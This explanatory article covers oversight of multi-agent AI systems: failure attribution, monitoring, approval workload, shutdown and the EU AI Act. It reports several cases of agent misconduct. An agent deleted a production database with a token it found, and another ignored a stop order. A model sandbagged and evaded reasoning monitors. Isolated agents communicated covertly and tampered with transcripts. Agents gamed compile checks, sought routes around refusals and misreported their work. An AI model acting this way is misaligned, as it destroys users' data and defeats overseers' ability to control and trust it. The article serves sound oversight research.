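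Software updates can interfere with a replay because new code may make different calls. A developer can declare the old and new versions compatible, but the engine can't check this. Anthropic runs the old and new versions of its research system side by side and gradually moves work to the new one, so that an update doesn't disrupt agents partway through a task.

### Compensating actions and repeated failures

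If an action can't be undone, a second action, called a compensating action, may offset it. A saga is a long task whose steps have compensating actions to run if a later step fails. If the refund desk reserves a replacement mug and then finds that it can't ship it, it can release the reservation. If it pays the wrong customer, it can ask for the money back, though the customer may refuse. It can send a correction to an email, but the customer may already have read the original. It therefore makes sense to put the steps that are hardest to reverse as late as possible.

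Compensating actions can fail halfway too, so they need their own records and keys. In a multi-agent system, the list of completed steps must be stored outside the context of the agent that carried them out, because that agent may be the one that crashed.

Some messages fail every time. For example, a customer's attachment might crash the case agent whenever it tries to open it, and the queue would keep delivering the email. After perhaps five attempts, the queue can move the message to a separate dead-letter queue for a person to examine. Retrying can be worthwhile because a model may answer correctly the next time, but each attempt uses tokens and may repeat actions the agent took before it failed. Before sending the message back for processing, the person should therefore check what the earlier attempts did.

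### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a programming agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which provides software for car rental businesses. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), an article published by IBM, describes the incident based on the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. Cursor's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a problem with credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's infrastructure provider.

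The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The token gave full access to Railway's programming interface, including permission to delete volumes. The test and production volumes had the same name, and Railway didn't ask for confirmation. The agent deleted the production volume and its backup in nine seconds. Rental businesses lost access to their reservations. Crane had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration.

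The agent couldn't undo the deletion. According to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, Railway later told Business Insider that it had recovered the data, and its founder said the company had patched the old endpoint involved.

This could happen without any of the software crashing or reporting an error. A checkpoint of the agent's history wouldn't have brought back the database, and an idempotency key would only have prevented a second deletion. Using more agents wouldn't necessarily have prevented it either, because a subagent with the same token could have sent the same command, and a lead agent waiting for its report would have learned of the deletion afterwards. Dividing the work would have helped only if the permissions were divided too, so that no agent working on the test system could reach a token for production.

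A single agent could work under the same restriction. Railway could also have required approval for the deletion, or kept deleted volumes recoverable for a few days. Storing the backups under separate credentials would have protected them even after the agent found the token.

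## Whether an overseer can find out what the agents did

Single-agent and multi-agent systems both leave a trace, but the traces are structured differently. At PocketOS, a single agent sent the command that deleted the database. When several agents share a task, an investigator must first work out which agent caused a failure and what information it had.

### One history or many

A single agent's trace is one ordered list. To find out what the model had in its context at step 12, an investigator reads steps 0 to 11. This works only if the harness saves everything. If it compacts the context partway through, the investigator needs both the summary and the original text. The list shows what the model could have used at each step, but not which lines it relied on.

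Several agents each leave their own list of records, along with the messages between them and any shared state. The lists overlap in time, and the clocks on different machines may differ by a few seconds. Software can handle this by giving every record a run identifier, shared by all records from the same task, and a link to its parent, the record that led directly to it.

Suppose a customer asks on 14 June for a $40 refund on order 4502, which arrived 44 days earlier, on 1 May. The 30-day rule excludes the order, but the shop pays anyway. The lead agent had started a second order agent because the first was slow. All nine records carry the same run identifier.

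| Record | Parent | Agent | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Lead agent | Receives the request |
| 2 | 1 | Lead agent | Starts order agent A |
| 3 | 2 | Order agent A | Reads the order: delivered 1 May |
| 4 | 3 | Order agent A | Reports "eligible, $40" |
| 5 | 1 | Lead agent | Starts order agent B |
| 6 | 5 | Order agent B | Reads the order: delivered 1 May |
| 7 | 6 | Order agent B | Reports "not eligible, 44 days" |
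| 8 | 4 | Lead agent | Tells the payment agent to pay $40 |
| 9 | 8 | Payment agent | Pays $40 |

Following the parent records back from the payment gives records 8, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The lead agent acted on A's report. A had the right date but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Now suppose record 8 has lost the link to its parent. The run identifier still groups the nine records, but the two reports contradict each other and the payment could have followed from either. The lead agent may have trusted A's wrong report, or it may have read B's correct one and ignored it. The developer needs to fix A in the first case and the lead agent in the second. Accurate clocks wouldn't show which happened, because B's report could have arrived before the payment instruction without the lead agent having read it. If a component also fails to copy the run identifier into its message, the payment looks like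 a separate job that nobody requested.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Software can join records from different tools only if the tools use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation and can point to a parent span. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends the standard to agents, with spans for operations such as creating an agent. According to Greptime (2026), releases up to May 2026 added conventions for running a workflow, retrieving documents and using the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools.

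The conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, where they had "Development" status and no official release as of 21 August. Names can still change, and version 1.37 replaced the field that identifies the model's provider. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that tools built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep their old format unless the user chooses the new one. Two agents in one system may therefore record the same fact under different names, and a search for one name will miss records that use the other. This mainly affects systems that combine agents from several suppliers, since a single loop usually has one harness and one format. Even a finished standard wouldn't ensure that developers record the contents of every message.

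### Which agent, and which step

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. They collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, one for each question, and their runs had at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One and had up to 130 steps.

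Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as a mistake that, if corrected, would have turned a failed run into a success. If a run has several, they choose the earliest. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the runs, or 27 minutes per run, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels.

GPT-4o then attempted the same job in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the error. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model was also given the right answer to the original question.

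| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 54.3 | 12.5 | 55.2 | 5.3 |
| Step by step | 35.2 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Repeated halving | 44.1 | 24.0 | 51.7 | 6.9 |

The paper's main accuracy figures, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, come from different methods and are averages that also include runs where the model wasn't given the right answer. Random choice averages about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so the best method for finding steps did only slightly better than guessing. On the longest logs, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

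A rough answer can still be useful. On the Magentic-One logs, the method that reads the whole log at once came within five steps of the decisive error 43% of the time. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as responsible for the most failures, so a developer could learn which agent to improve even though the verdict on any one run might be wrong.

### What the log leaves out

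Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote, but not the full prompt and history that each agent received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that a developer couldn't reliably find the cause of the failure from such a log in at least 21% of the 184 cases. They collected 220 new failed runs and recorded each model call's complete input, the tool results and the system's configuration.

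An investigating agent that could search these full records named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and configuration, its scores fell to about 54% and 17%. Letting it rerun the system from a suspected step raised the step score to 33.3% but hardly changed the agent score.

Leaving inputs out of the record is probably a bigger problem with several agents. In a single loop, an investigator can rebuild most of what the model saw from the earlier outputs and tool results. With a subagent, the output may not show what instructions it received, including whether the lead agent passed on the 30-day rule. A subagent that never received the rule and one that ignored it could both write "eligible, $40".

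### Why the agent is easier to find

Part of the difference arises because a judge can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent, as Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Suppose the web-browsing agent took 12 of a run's 30 steps, including the decisive one. A judge who picks one of those 12 at random finds the right agent but has only a one in 12 chance of finding the right step.

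Agents' roles can also help an overseer trace a mistake. If the final answer lacks a fact from a website, the web-browsing agent is an obvious place to look, even if the overseer doesn't yet know which of its searches went wrong.

Which step an investigator blames for a failure depends on how the decisive error is defined. Suppose an order agent misreads a date at step 4, and a checker whose job is to compare dates approves the result at step 6. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive error is at step 4, because correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would place it at step 6, because the system could still recover until the checker missed the mistake. In the first round of labelling, their experts agreed less about the step than about the agent (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 against 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

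Early mistakes are especially hard to locate. In Magentic-One's runs, Chen and colleagues' method found 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of the run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. A wrong assumption in the opening plan may look reasonable until a search based on it fails 20 steps later.

### Very long traces

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test, in which a model had to find and classify every error in a trace. The error categories include tool and system faults as well as the reasoning and coordination failures in Cemri and colleagues' list. The 148 traces use a format based on OpenTelemetry and contain 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the type right for 11% of errors.

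It scored 18.3% on web-research traces from a manager and a search agent, and 5.0% on programming traces from a single agent. This doesn't show that two agents are easier to follow than one, because the tasks and models differed and the researchers gave the single agent extra constraints to provoke errors. The single-agent traces were also more than twice as long, averaging about 617,000 tokens (about 460,000 words) against 287,000, and three of the eight models couldn't fit them in their context windows. A single loop may keep the whole record in one place, but a record that long is far more than a person can read after every failed run.

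### Results in 2026

Scores on Who&When have risen considerably. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a run as a tree of calls. Its filter, DuoTrace, is trained on successful runs. It selects the most unusual fifth of the steps in a failed run and passes them to a language model, along with the steps directly above and below them in the tree. Adding the filter to six existing methods raised accuracy by an average of 11.2 percentage points for identifying the agent at fault and 7.7 for identifying the step, which suggests that irrelevant text was part of the difficulty. *FALAT* (2026) instead searches along the dependencies between steps, and *ReCast* (2026) trains a model to represent steps in a way that separates the decisive one from the rest. Zheng and colleagues simply prompted current models to find the error.

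| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best method in each column | 54.3 | 25.5 | 55.2 | 7.0 |
| *FALAT* | 68.0 | 46.0 | 73.0 | 29.1 |
| *ReCast* | Not given | 45.4 | Not given | 33.3 |
| DuoTrace with an earlier method, CORRECT | 72.2 | 58.7 | 72.4 | 31.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

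Even the best of these methods miss the exact step in most of the long runs. The percentages for Opus 5 are consistent with a test of only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so one long run would change its score on long runs by 3.6 points.

Scores also depend heavily on the dataset. *ReCast* found 84.1% of decisive steps on another dataset, AFTraj-2K, and *ASCon* (2026) reports 63.9% for steps and 81.6% for agents on its main test. Some newer datasets, including one with 12,326 runs that *CatchBench* (2026) describes, contain mistakes that researchers inserted. Researchers know exactly where an inserted mistake is, but it may be easier to spot than a natural one.

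A method may score well at finding the step where a run failed without reading the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that on failed customer-service runs, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of these failures, the agent gave up while it could still have completed the task, and by convention the label marks the point where it gave up. Replaying the runs confirmed that a step had made the goal unreachable in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did little better than chance. The paper recommends reporting how far a method beats such a rule, and several published methods still clearly beat it on other datasets.

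### Which design is easier to investigate

Dividing the work helps oversight because agents have to send each other information that a single agent might never write down. In the example of order 4502, the report "eligible, $40" comes right after a delivery date of 1 May, so a person or an automated rule can detect the contradiction. A single agent might read the order and pay without writing anything in between.

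Separate permissions also narrow the search. If only the payment agent can make payments, an unexplained payment must have gone through it. Separate logs let an investigator compare accounts of the same event, for example by checking an agent's claim to have sent an email against the mail server's record. Such checks are useful because agents' messages can be false, as when the programming agent reported adding a check that was missing from the merged code.

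But a single agent can have many of the same safeguards. Its payment tool could require it to state the delivery date and its reason for paying, and every tool could keep its own log. With a single agent, there are also no links between agents to lose and no subagent summaries that could hide the original evidence.

Chen and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. Their 220 runs included 44 from SWE-agent, a single-agent programming system whose planning, coordination and tool-using parts they treated as separate agents. With full records, their investigator found the responsible part in 63.6% of SWE-agent's failures and the responsible step in 29.6%, compared with 67.0% and 30.8% for Magentic-One. The tasks differed, so this doesn't prove that the designs are equally easy to investigate, but the gap between the two systems was much smaller than the drop in accuracy from leaving out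 inputs and configuration. For a developer who wants traceable failures, complete records probably matter more than the number of agents.

### Written reasoning as evidence

The written reasoning in a trace can reveal why an agent acted, as o3's private notes did in Yadav and colleagues' experiment. But a model can act for reasons it doesn't write down, so reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence than an admission.

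Monitoring a model's reasoning may also be getting less effective. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model's monitorability, or how well an observer can detect misconduct from its reasoning, is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it deliberately underperformed without being detected. The model's system card calls the change a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

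These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they show more about what it can do than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign of hidden codes in the reasoning and considers Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if a monitor relies on written reasoning, fewer flags could mean better behaviour, less revealing reasoning, or both.

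A calculation with invented numbers shows why lower monitorability matters. Suppose one run in 100 involves misconduct, and the reasoning reveals it in 80% of those runs and produces no false alarms. If the reasoning in a run looks clean, the chance of misconduct is about 0.2%. If the reasoning reveals only 40% of misconduct, that chance triples to about 0.6%.

OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. They could examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far an agent's activations departed from those in successful runs. This measure ranked a failed run above a successful one about 79% of the time, compared with 64% for transcript length. A language model asked to judge the same runs called 99% of them failures. Activations are less useful to a company that rents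 a model and can't see inside it. They also suggest that something unusual happened without showing what it was.

For most investigations, the best evidence is what other software recorded. The bank's confirmation proves that the payment happened, whatever the agent wrote about it. Messages between agents are weaker evidence than these records but stronger than an agent's own account. An instruction to pay $40 visibly affects what the receiving agent does, so it shows what that agent acted on, even if the sender's reasons remain unclear.

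### Harm that no single action reveals

An overseer can have accurate records of every action and still miss the harm if its monitor checks each action separately. Suppose the refund desk requires a person's approval for any refund above $200. An agent that pays $50 five times on the same order has refunded $250 without approval. To catch this, the monitor has to add up the payments for each order.

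With several agents, the records of one incident may also be spread across different logs. Suppose one agent changes the email address on a customer's account, a second sends a password link to the new address, and a third issues store credit. Each action may be routine, but together they could give a stranger the account and the credit. If the three requests arrived separately, they have different run identifiers, and a monitor that looks at one run at a time won't connect them unless it also groups the records by account.

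Some failures involve no wrong action. In the customer-service runs where the agent gave up too soon, it caused harm by failing to do something, such as issue a refund the customer was owed. To catch these failures, as with wrong actions that are reported as successful, a monitor has to compare the outcome with the request.

A single loop's actions are easier to review as a whole sequence because they are already in order, provided they all belong to one run. OpenAI says its internal monitoring of Astra and similar models covers complete runs, including their reasoning. It has also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools in its public deployment, which takes significant computing power. Reviewing a complete run can reveal a pattern that separate checks miss, though perhaps too late to stop the behaviour.

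### Message paths outside the design

All these methods assume that the records show how agents influenced each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026.

A diagram of the intended design would have shown separate agents with no links between them. So a developer who runs many single agents side by side can't assume that each agent's history is a complete record of what happened, or that the runs are independent. Parent links have a similar weakness, since they cover only the connections the software was built to record. To check whether the agents communicated in other ways, an overseer also needs records of network traffic, file storage and shared services, kept where the agents can't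 change them.

METR's record was incomplete even with OpenAI's help. Its data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity, and about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated were inaccurate in places because agents had tampered with them. The investigators also had so much text to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

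## Whether people can intervene in time

Finding out what an agent did is only useful for preventing harm if someone can still change the result. People can set permissions before a run, approve single actions, interrupt the run, correct it or shut it down. Where they do this depends on the design:

| | One loop | Lead agent with subagents | Publish/subscribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission set beforehand | The harness or tool checks every call | Each subagent has its own tools and credentials | Each component has its own credentials and list of topics |
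| Approval of an action | The loop waits before the tool call | The subagent waits, and the lead agent may have to wait for it | A message stays in a holding topic until a person releases it |
| Interruption | The harness pauses after the current step | The harness has to pause the subagents as well as the lead agent | Every subscriber has to pause, and messages collect in the queues |
| Correction | A person adds a message to the history | The lead agent has to tell every subagent that used the wrong information | A new message has to reach every component that acted on the old one |
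| Shutdown | The harness ends one process | The harness ends every process the lead agent started | An operator stops the subscribers, holds the queues and turns off the triggers |

Only permissions work without anyone watching the run. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, so someone watching would probably have been too late to stop it. It also matters whether software enforces the limit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

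A person can sometimes correct an action while approving it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can request a simple confirmation or hand the action back to a person, who can change its details before it is carried out. At the refund desk, an employee could reduce a $40 refund to $20 instead of rejecting it.

### The workload of approval

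Suppose 50 agents each ask for approval once every ten minutes:

```
50 agents × 6 requests an hour   = 300 requests an hour
3,600 seconds / 300 requests     = one request every 12 seconds
```

If 300 requests arrive each hour and a careful decision takes 30 seconds, one person can decide only 120 of them in that time. The backlog grows by 180 an hour and reaches 1,440 by the end of an eight-hour day.

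Fifty agents send the same total number of approval requests whether they work as a team or separately, but dividing a task among agents makes its requests arrive faster. If a task involves 60 requests, a single agent that takes ten hours sends one every ten minutes, while ten agents that finish in an hour together send one every minute. Waiting for approval can therefore use up much of the time that parallel work saves.

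People can make decisions more often than once every 30 seconds, but they may miss more. Ting Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group reviewed every action, and another saw only the actions a model escalated. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

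| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of extra actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Participants who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that rate, one person could answer 300 requests in 40 minutes, but these participants approved two in five of the extra actions.

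Standing rules did worst mainly because participants set 81% of them to "ask", which left the decision for later. Participants then approved 133 of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group. Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might welcome $12 insurance she hadn't requested. Ting Yan also assigned some later participants directly to the standing-rules group, so assignment wasn't fully random.

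### Asking less often

A developer can reduce the 300 requests by asking only about some actions.

| Rule | Requests an hour | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 300 | The person approves without reading |
| Ask only about irreversible actions | 2.4, if they make up 0.8% | The system treats a harmful action as reversible |
| Ask about a random one in 20 | 15 | Most single harmful actions go ahead |
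| A model reviews everything and escalates 5% | 15 | The model misses a harmful action and nobody else looks |

The 0.8% comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), for which Claude classified nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where work is often easy to undo. A refund desk would have a much higher share of hard-to-reverse actions. If each case takes five tool calls and two of them, a payment and an email, are hard to reverse, the share is 40%.

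Users may also find it hard to tell from a command whether its effects can be undone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. In 290 reports of agents damaging files, problems with user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval was a factor in 80, and prompts that didn't explain the effects were a factor in 31.

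Random checks are better for measuring errors than for preventing them. If a person checks one action in 20, a single harmful action has a 95% chance of going unchecked. If agents make the same mistake 20 times, the person has a 64% chance of seeing at least one case (1 − 0.95²⁰). This may be enough when the shop can undo the other 19.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that escalating more actions can make a system less safe, because each request uses up the reviewer's attention. It relies on modelling and didn't test people. Suppose, for example, that 10 of 500 actions are harmful. If a tired reviewer sees all 500 and catches 5% of the harmful ones, the review stops 0.5 on average. If a filter sends a fresher reviewer only 25 actions, including eight of the harmful ones, and that reviewer catches 17% of those, the review stops about 1.4. Software that blocked those eight actions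 outright would stop far more than either reviewer, although it might also block legitimate refunds.

Asking for approval less often doesn't help if the request leaves out what the person needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may lie outside the action. "Pay $40 on order 4502" looks like any other refund unless the request also gives the delivery date of 1 May. With subagents, that date may be in another agent's context, so software should fetch it from the order database and show it with the request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that approval requests also show whether the user could recover from the action.

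### How often users approve and interrupt

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to act but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the actions are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. People may read plans more carefully, or they may find more in a plan to disagree with. Either way, this is some evidence for asking a person to approve a lead agent's division of the work instead of every action by its subagents. The approval would have to limit what the subagents can do, because a plan to "refund the affected customers" leaves the subagents to decide which customers were affected.

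Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous requests. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a model checks each action, blocked 89% of the commands.

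The counts for individual commands show how little the testers would have added to auto mode:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, people caught six. Using both checks would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and approving a command couldn't harm anything they cared about, so real users may be more careful. The comparison also doesn't show how often auto mode blocks harmless commands. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default for many users, which it started doing on 14 August. On 22 October, it announced it was extending the default to most Claude apps.

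Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. In a separate test by Apollo Research, a safety company, auto mode missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

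*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The share of turns (periods from when Claude starts working until it stops) that users interrupted also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

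An interruption doesn't necessarily prevent harm. The most common reason for interrupting Claude was to add technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow or doing too much (17%). An interruption also has to come during the turn. The median turn took about 45 seconds, which gives a user little time to notice a mistake. By early January, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes, and few people would watch closely for that long.

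Agents can also stop themselves to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps when the agent knows it is unsure, but an agent that has confidently misread a delivery date, for example, won't ask about it.

### Reviewing the reviewers

If auto mode blocks an action, Claude may find another route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. If no user is available, the session ends. Auto mode applies the same rules to a subagent's actions and reviews the subagent's full history when it finishes, according to BestHub's *Claude Code Auto Mode Eliminates Manual Approvals*.

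*Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents look for alternative paths after a refusal. In a team, one of those paths could be another agent. If a person rejects a payment agent's refund, the lead agent might assign the same refund to a second payment agent, whose request could reach a different employee. To prevent this, the software should record the refusal under the order number so that it applies to every agent.

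Employers can also test the people who approve agents' actions by planting known errors in the agents' output, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. If a shop plants 20 bad refunds among a day's requests and an employee catches 12, the shop has evidence that its approval process misses about two in five bad refunds. The paper also recommends rotating people between tasks and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when the output is approved.

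### One engineer supervising the Bun port

Sumner supervised about 50 workflows during the 11-day translation of Bun into Rust. In the busiest hour, his agents made 695 commits, or about one every five seconds. The final change added 1,009,272 lines. Reading them at one line per second without a break would have taken 280 hours, but 11 days contain only 264, so he couldn't have read them all before merging.

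| Who or what checked | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Sumner | The translation guide, the workflows' output, many pairs of old and new files, and whether the tests were really running |
| Other Claude agents | Every change, with two reviewers for each |
| The Rust compiler | About 16,000 errors after the first translation |
| Bun's existing tests | 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks on one version of Linux, and similar numbers on other systems |

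Sumner mostly corrected the process that produced the code. When he asked for the code to compile, for example, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Because scripts controlled the loops, one edit could change the behaviour of dozens of agents. This is an advantage of fixed workflows over agents that organise their own work.

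The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and then broke), which the team has since fixed. In one, a line that ran a check also updated a list the program needed. The line looked almost the same in both languages, but Rust removes that kind of check from release versions, so the update disappeared from them while test versions worked normally. The reviewing agents were looking for differences between the old and new code, and this line had almost none.

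Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without changes. A team building something new has no such tests, and agents that write both the program and its tests may make the same mistake in both. Sumner also merged the code before he was confident enough to release it, which left time to find faults. Claude Code has used the port since June, and Willison found traces of the port in his own copy of Claude Code. The case shows that one engineer can supervise 64 agents when software can check most of the result, but it doesn't show that one employee could supervise 64 agents that send payments.

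### Whose permissions a subagent holds

A subagent can use whatever credentials its harness gives it, which may belong to the user, to an account that the whole company shares, or to the particular task. A subagent that only needs to read one order may be able to do everything the user can if it has the user's login. A shared account also makes it harder to tell afterwards which agent acted.

Credentials for a single task can become narrower at each handoff:

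```
shop → lead agent:           refunds on any order, up to $200 in total, today
lead agent → payment agent:  one refund on order 4417, up to $40, for 10 minutes
```

The payment agent should have only as much of the lead agent's authority as its task needs. As with the 30-day rule, the payment service has to enforce this limit. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy instead of letting it grow with the agent's capability. By that reasoning, developers can limit even a very capable payment agent to one $40 refund.

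If a lead agent with a $200 spending limit gives the same limit to each of four subagents, the subagents can spend $800 in total without any of them exceeding its limit. To keep the total within $200, the payment service has to deduct every payment from one shared balance.

An agent can also exceed its own permissions by asking another agent to act. Suppose the case agent can't make payments but can message a payment agent that can refund any order. If the payment agent does whatever the case agent asks, the case agent can in effect refund any order too. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The payment service can prevent it by checking what the original request authorised as well as what the payment agent is allowed to do.

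An agent can't compensate a customer, so people or organisations have to answer for the result. The shop chose to let software handle refunds, so it should answer to its customers, even if it can later recover money from a supplier. Within the shop, each permission should have a named owner who can narrow or withdraw it. It would be unfair to put all the blame on the employee who approved a bad refund if she had 12 seconds to decide and the request didn't show the delivery date.

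### Stopping every agent

When a person stops a lead agent, its subagents may keep running because they are separate processes, possibly on other machines. They stop only if the harness passes the order on to them. In publish/subscribe systems, messages are designed to remain after their senders stop, and a payment service that receives one may have no record of the lead agent.

Suppose 40 approved refunds of $40 are waiting in a queue, and the payment service handles one every three seconds. If an employee stops only the lead agent, the service can keep paying for two minutes and send out $1,600. Recovery features can make this worse. A durable execution engine may treat the stop as a crash and restart the agent, and a scheduled trigger may start a new one.

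A safer shutdown begins with the actions that do the most damage:

1. The payment service stops accepting new payments, and the operator withdraws the agents' credentials.
2. The operator turns off triggers, retries and automatic restarts.
3. The harness stops every agent with the same run identifier, including subagents of subagents.
4. The queues hold their messages without delivering or deleting them.
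5. An employee compares the shop's records with the bank's to find payments that were already on their way.

When someone orders a stop, the payment service and the queues should carry out their steps without any agent's cooperation. The order should also cover work that starts later, since a subagent might launch another one while the harness is listing what to stop.

A single loop is easier to shut down than a group of agents because it has one process and sends no messages to other agents, but its last payment may still go through. If fifty single loops share a fault, they also need a shared way to stop. Stopping immediately can leave a case half finished, so it isn't always safest. The harness can let the agent complete a short step first if that step can't do further harm.

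### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A refund desk for mugs probably wouldn't count. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. The text published by the law firms Mishcon de Reya and activemind.legal says that the people assigned to oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

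- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure so that it halts "in a safe state".

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry group.

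Article 14 treats "the system" as one thing and doesn't mention systems of several agents. If an employer combines a screening agent from one company with an interview agent from another, the article doesn't specify which company must provide a stop button that works on both, or whether the button must also hold messages already in a queue. It doesn't define a safe state for a team in which one agent has rejected an applicant and another is still checking her qualifications. It also sets no limit on how many agents one person may oversee, so whether 300 requests an hour is acceptable depends on what counts as "appropriate and proportionate".

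Knowing about automation bias may do little to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the setting it's used in cause the bias. The testers in Anthropic's study became less likely to catch dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, and a warning about bias wouldn't have reduced the number of prompts.

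Anthropic argues that it is too early to require particular forms of oversight, and that approving every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often, but its argument fits the wording of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which concerns what people are able to do. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists forthcoming European Commission guidelines on Articles 8(2) (general requirements for high-risk systems), 9(10) (risk management) and 17(3) (quality management). None of these provisions covers the oversight of several agents.
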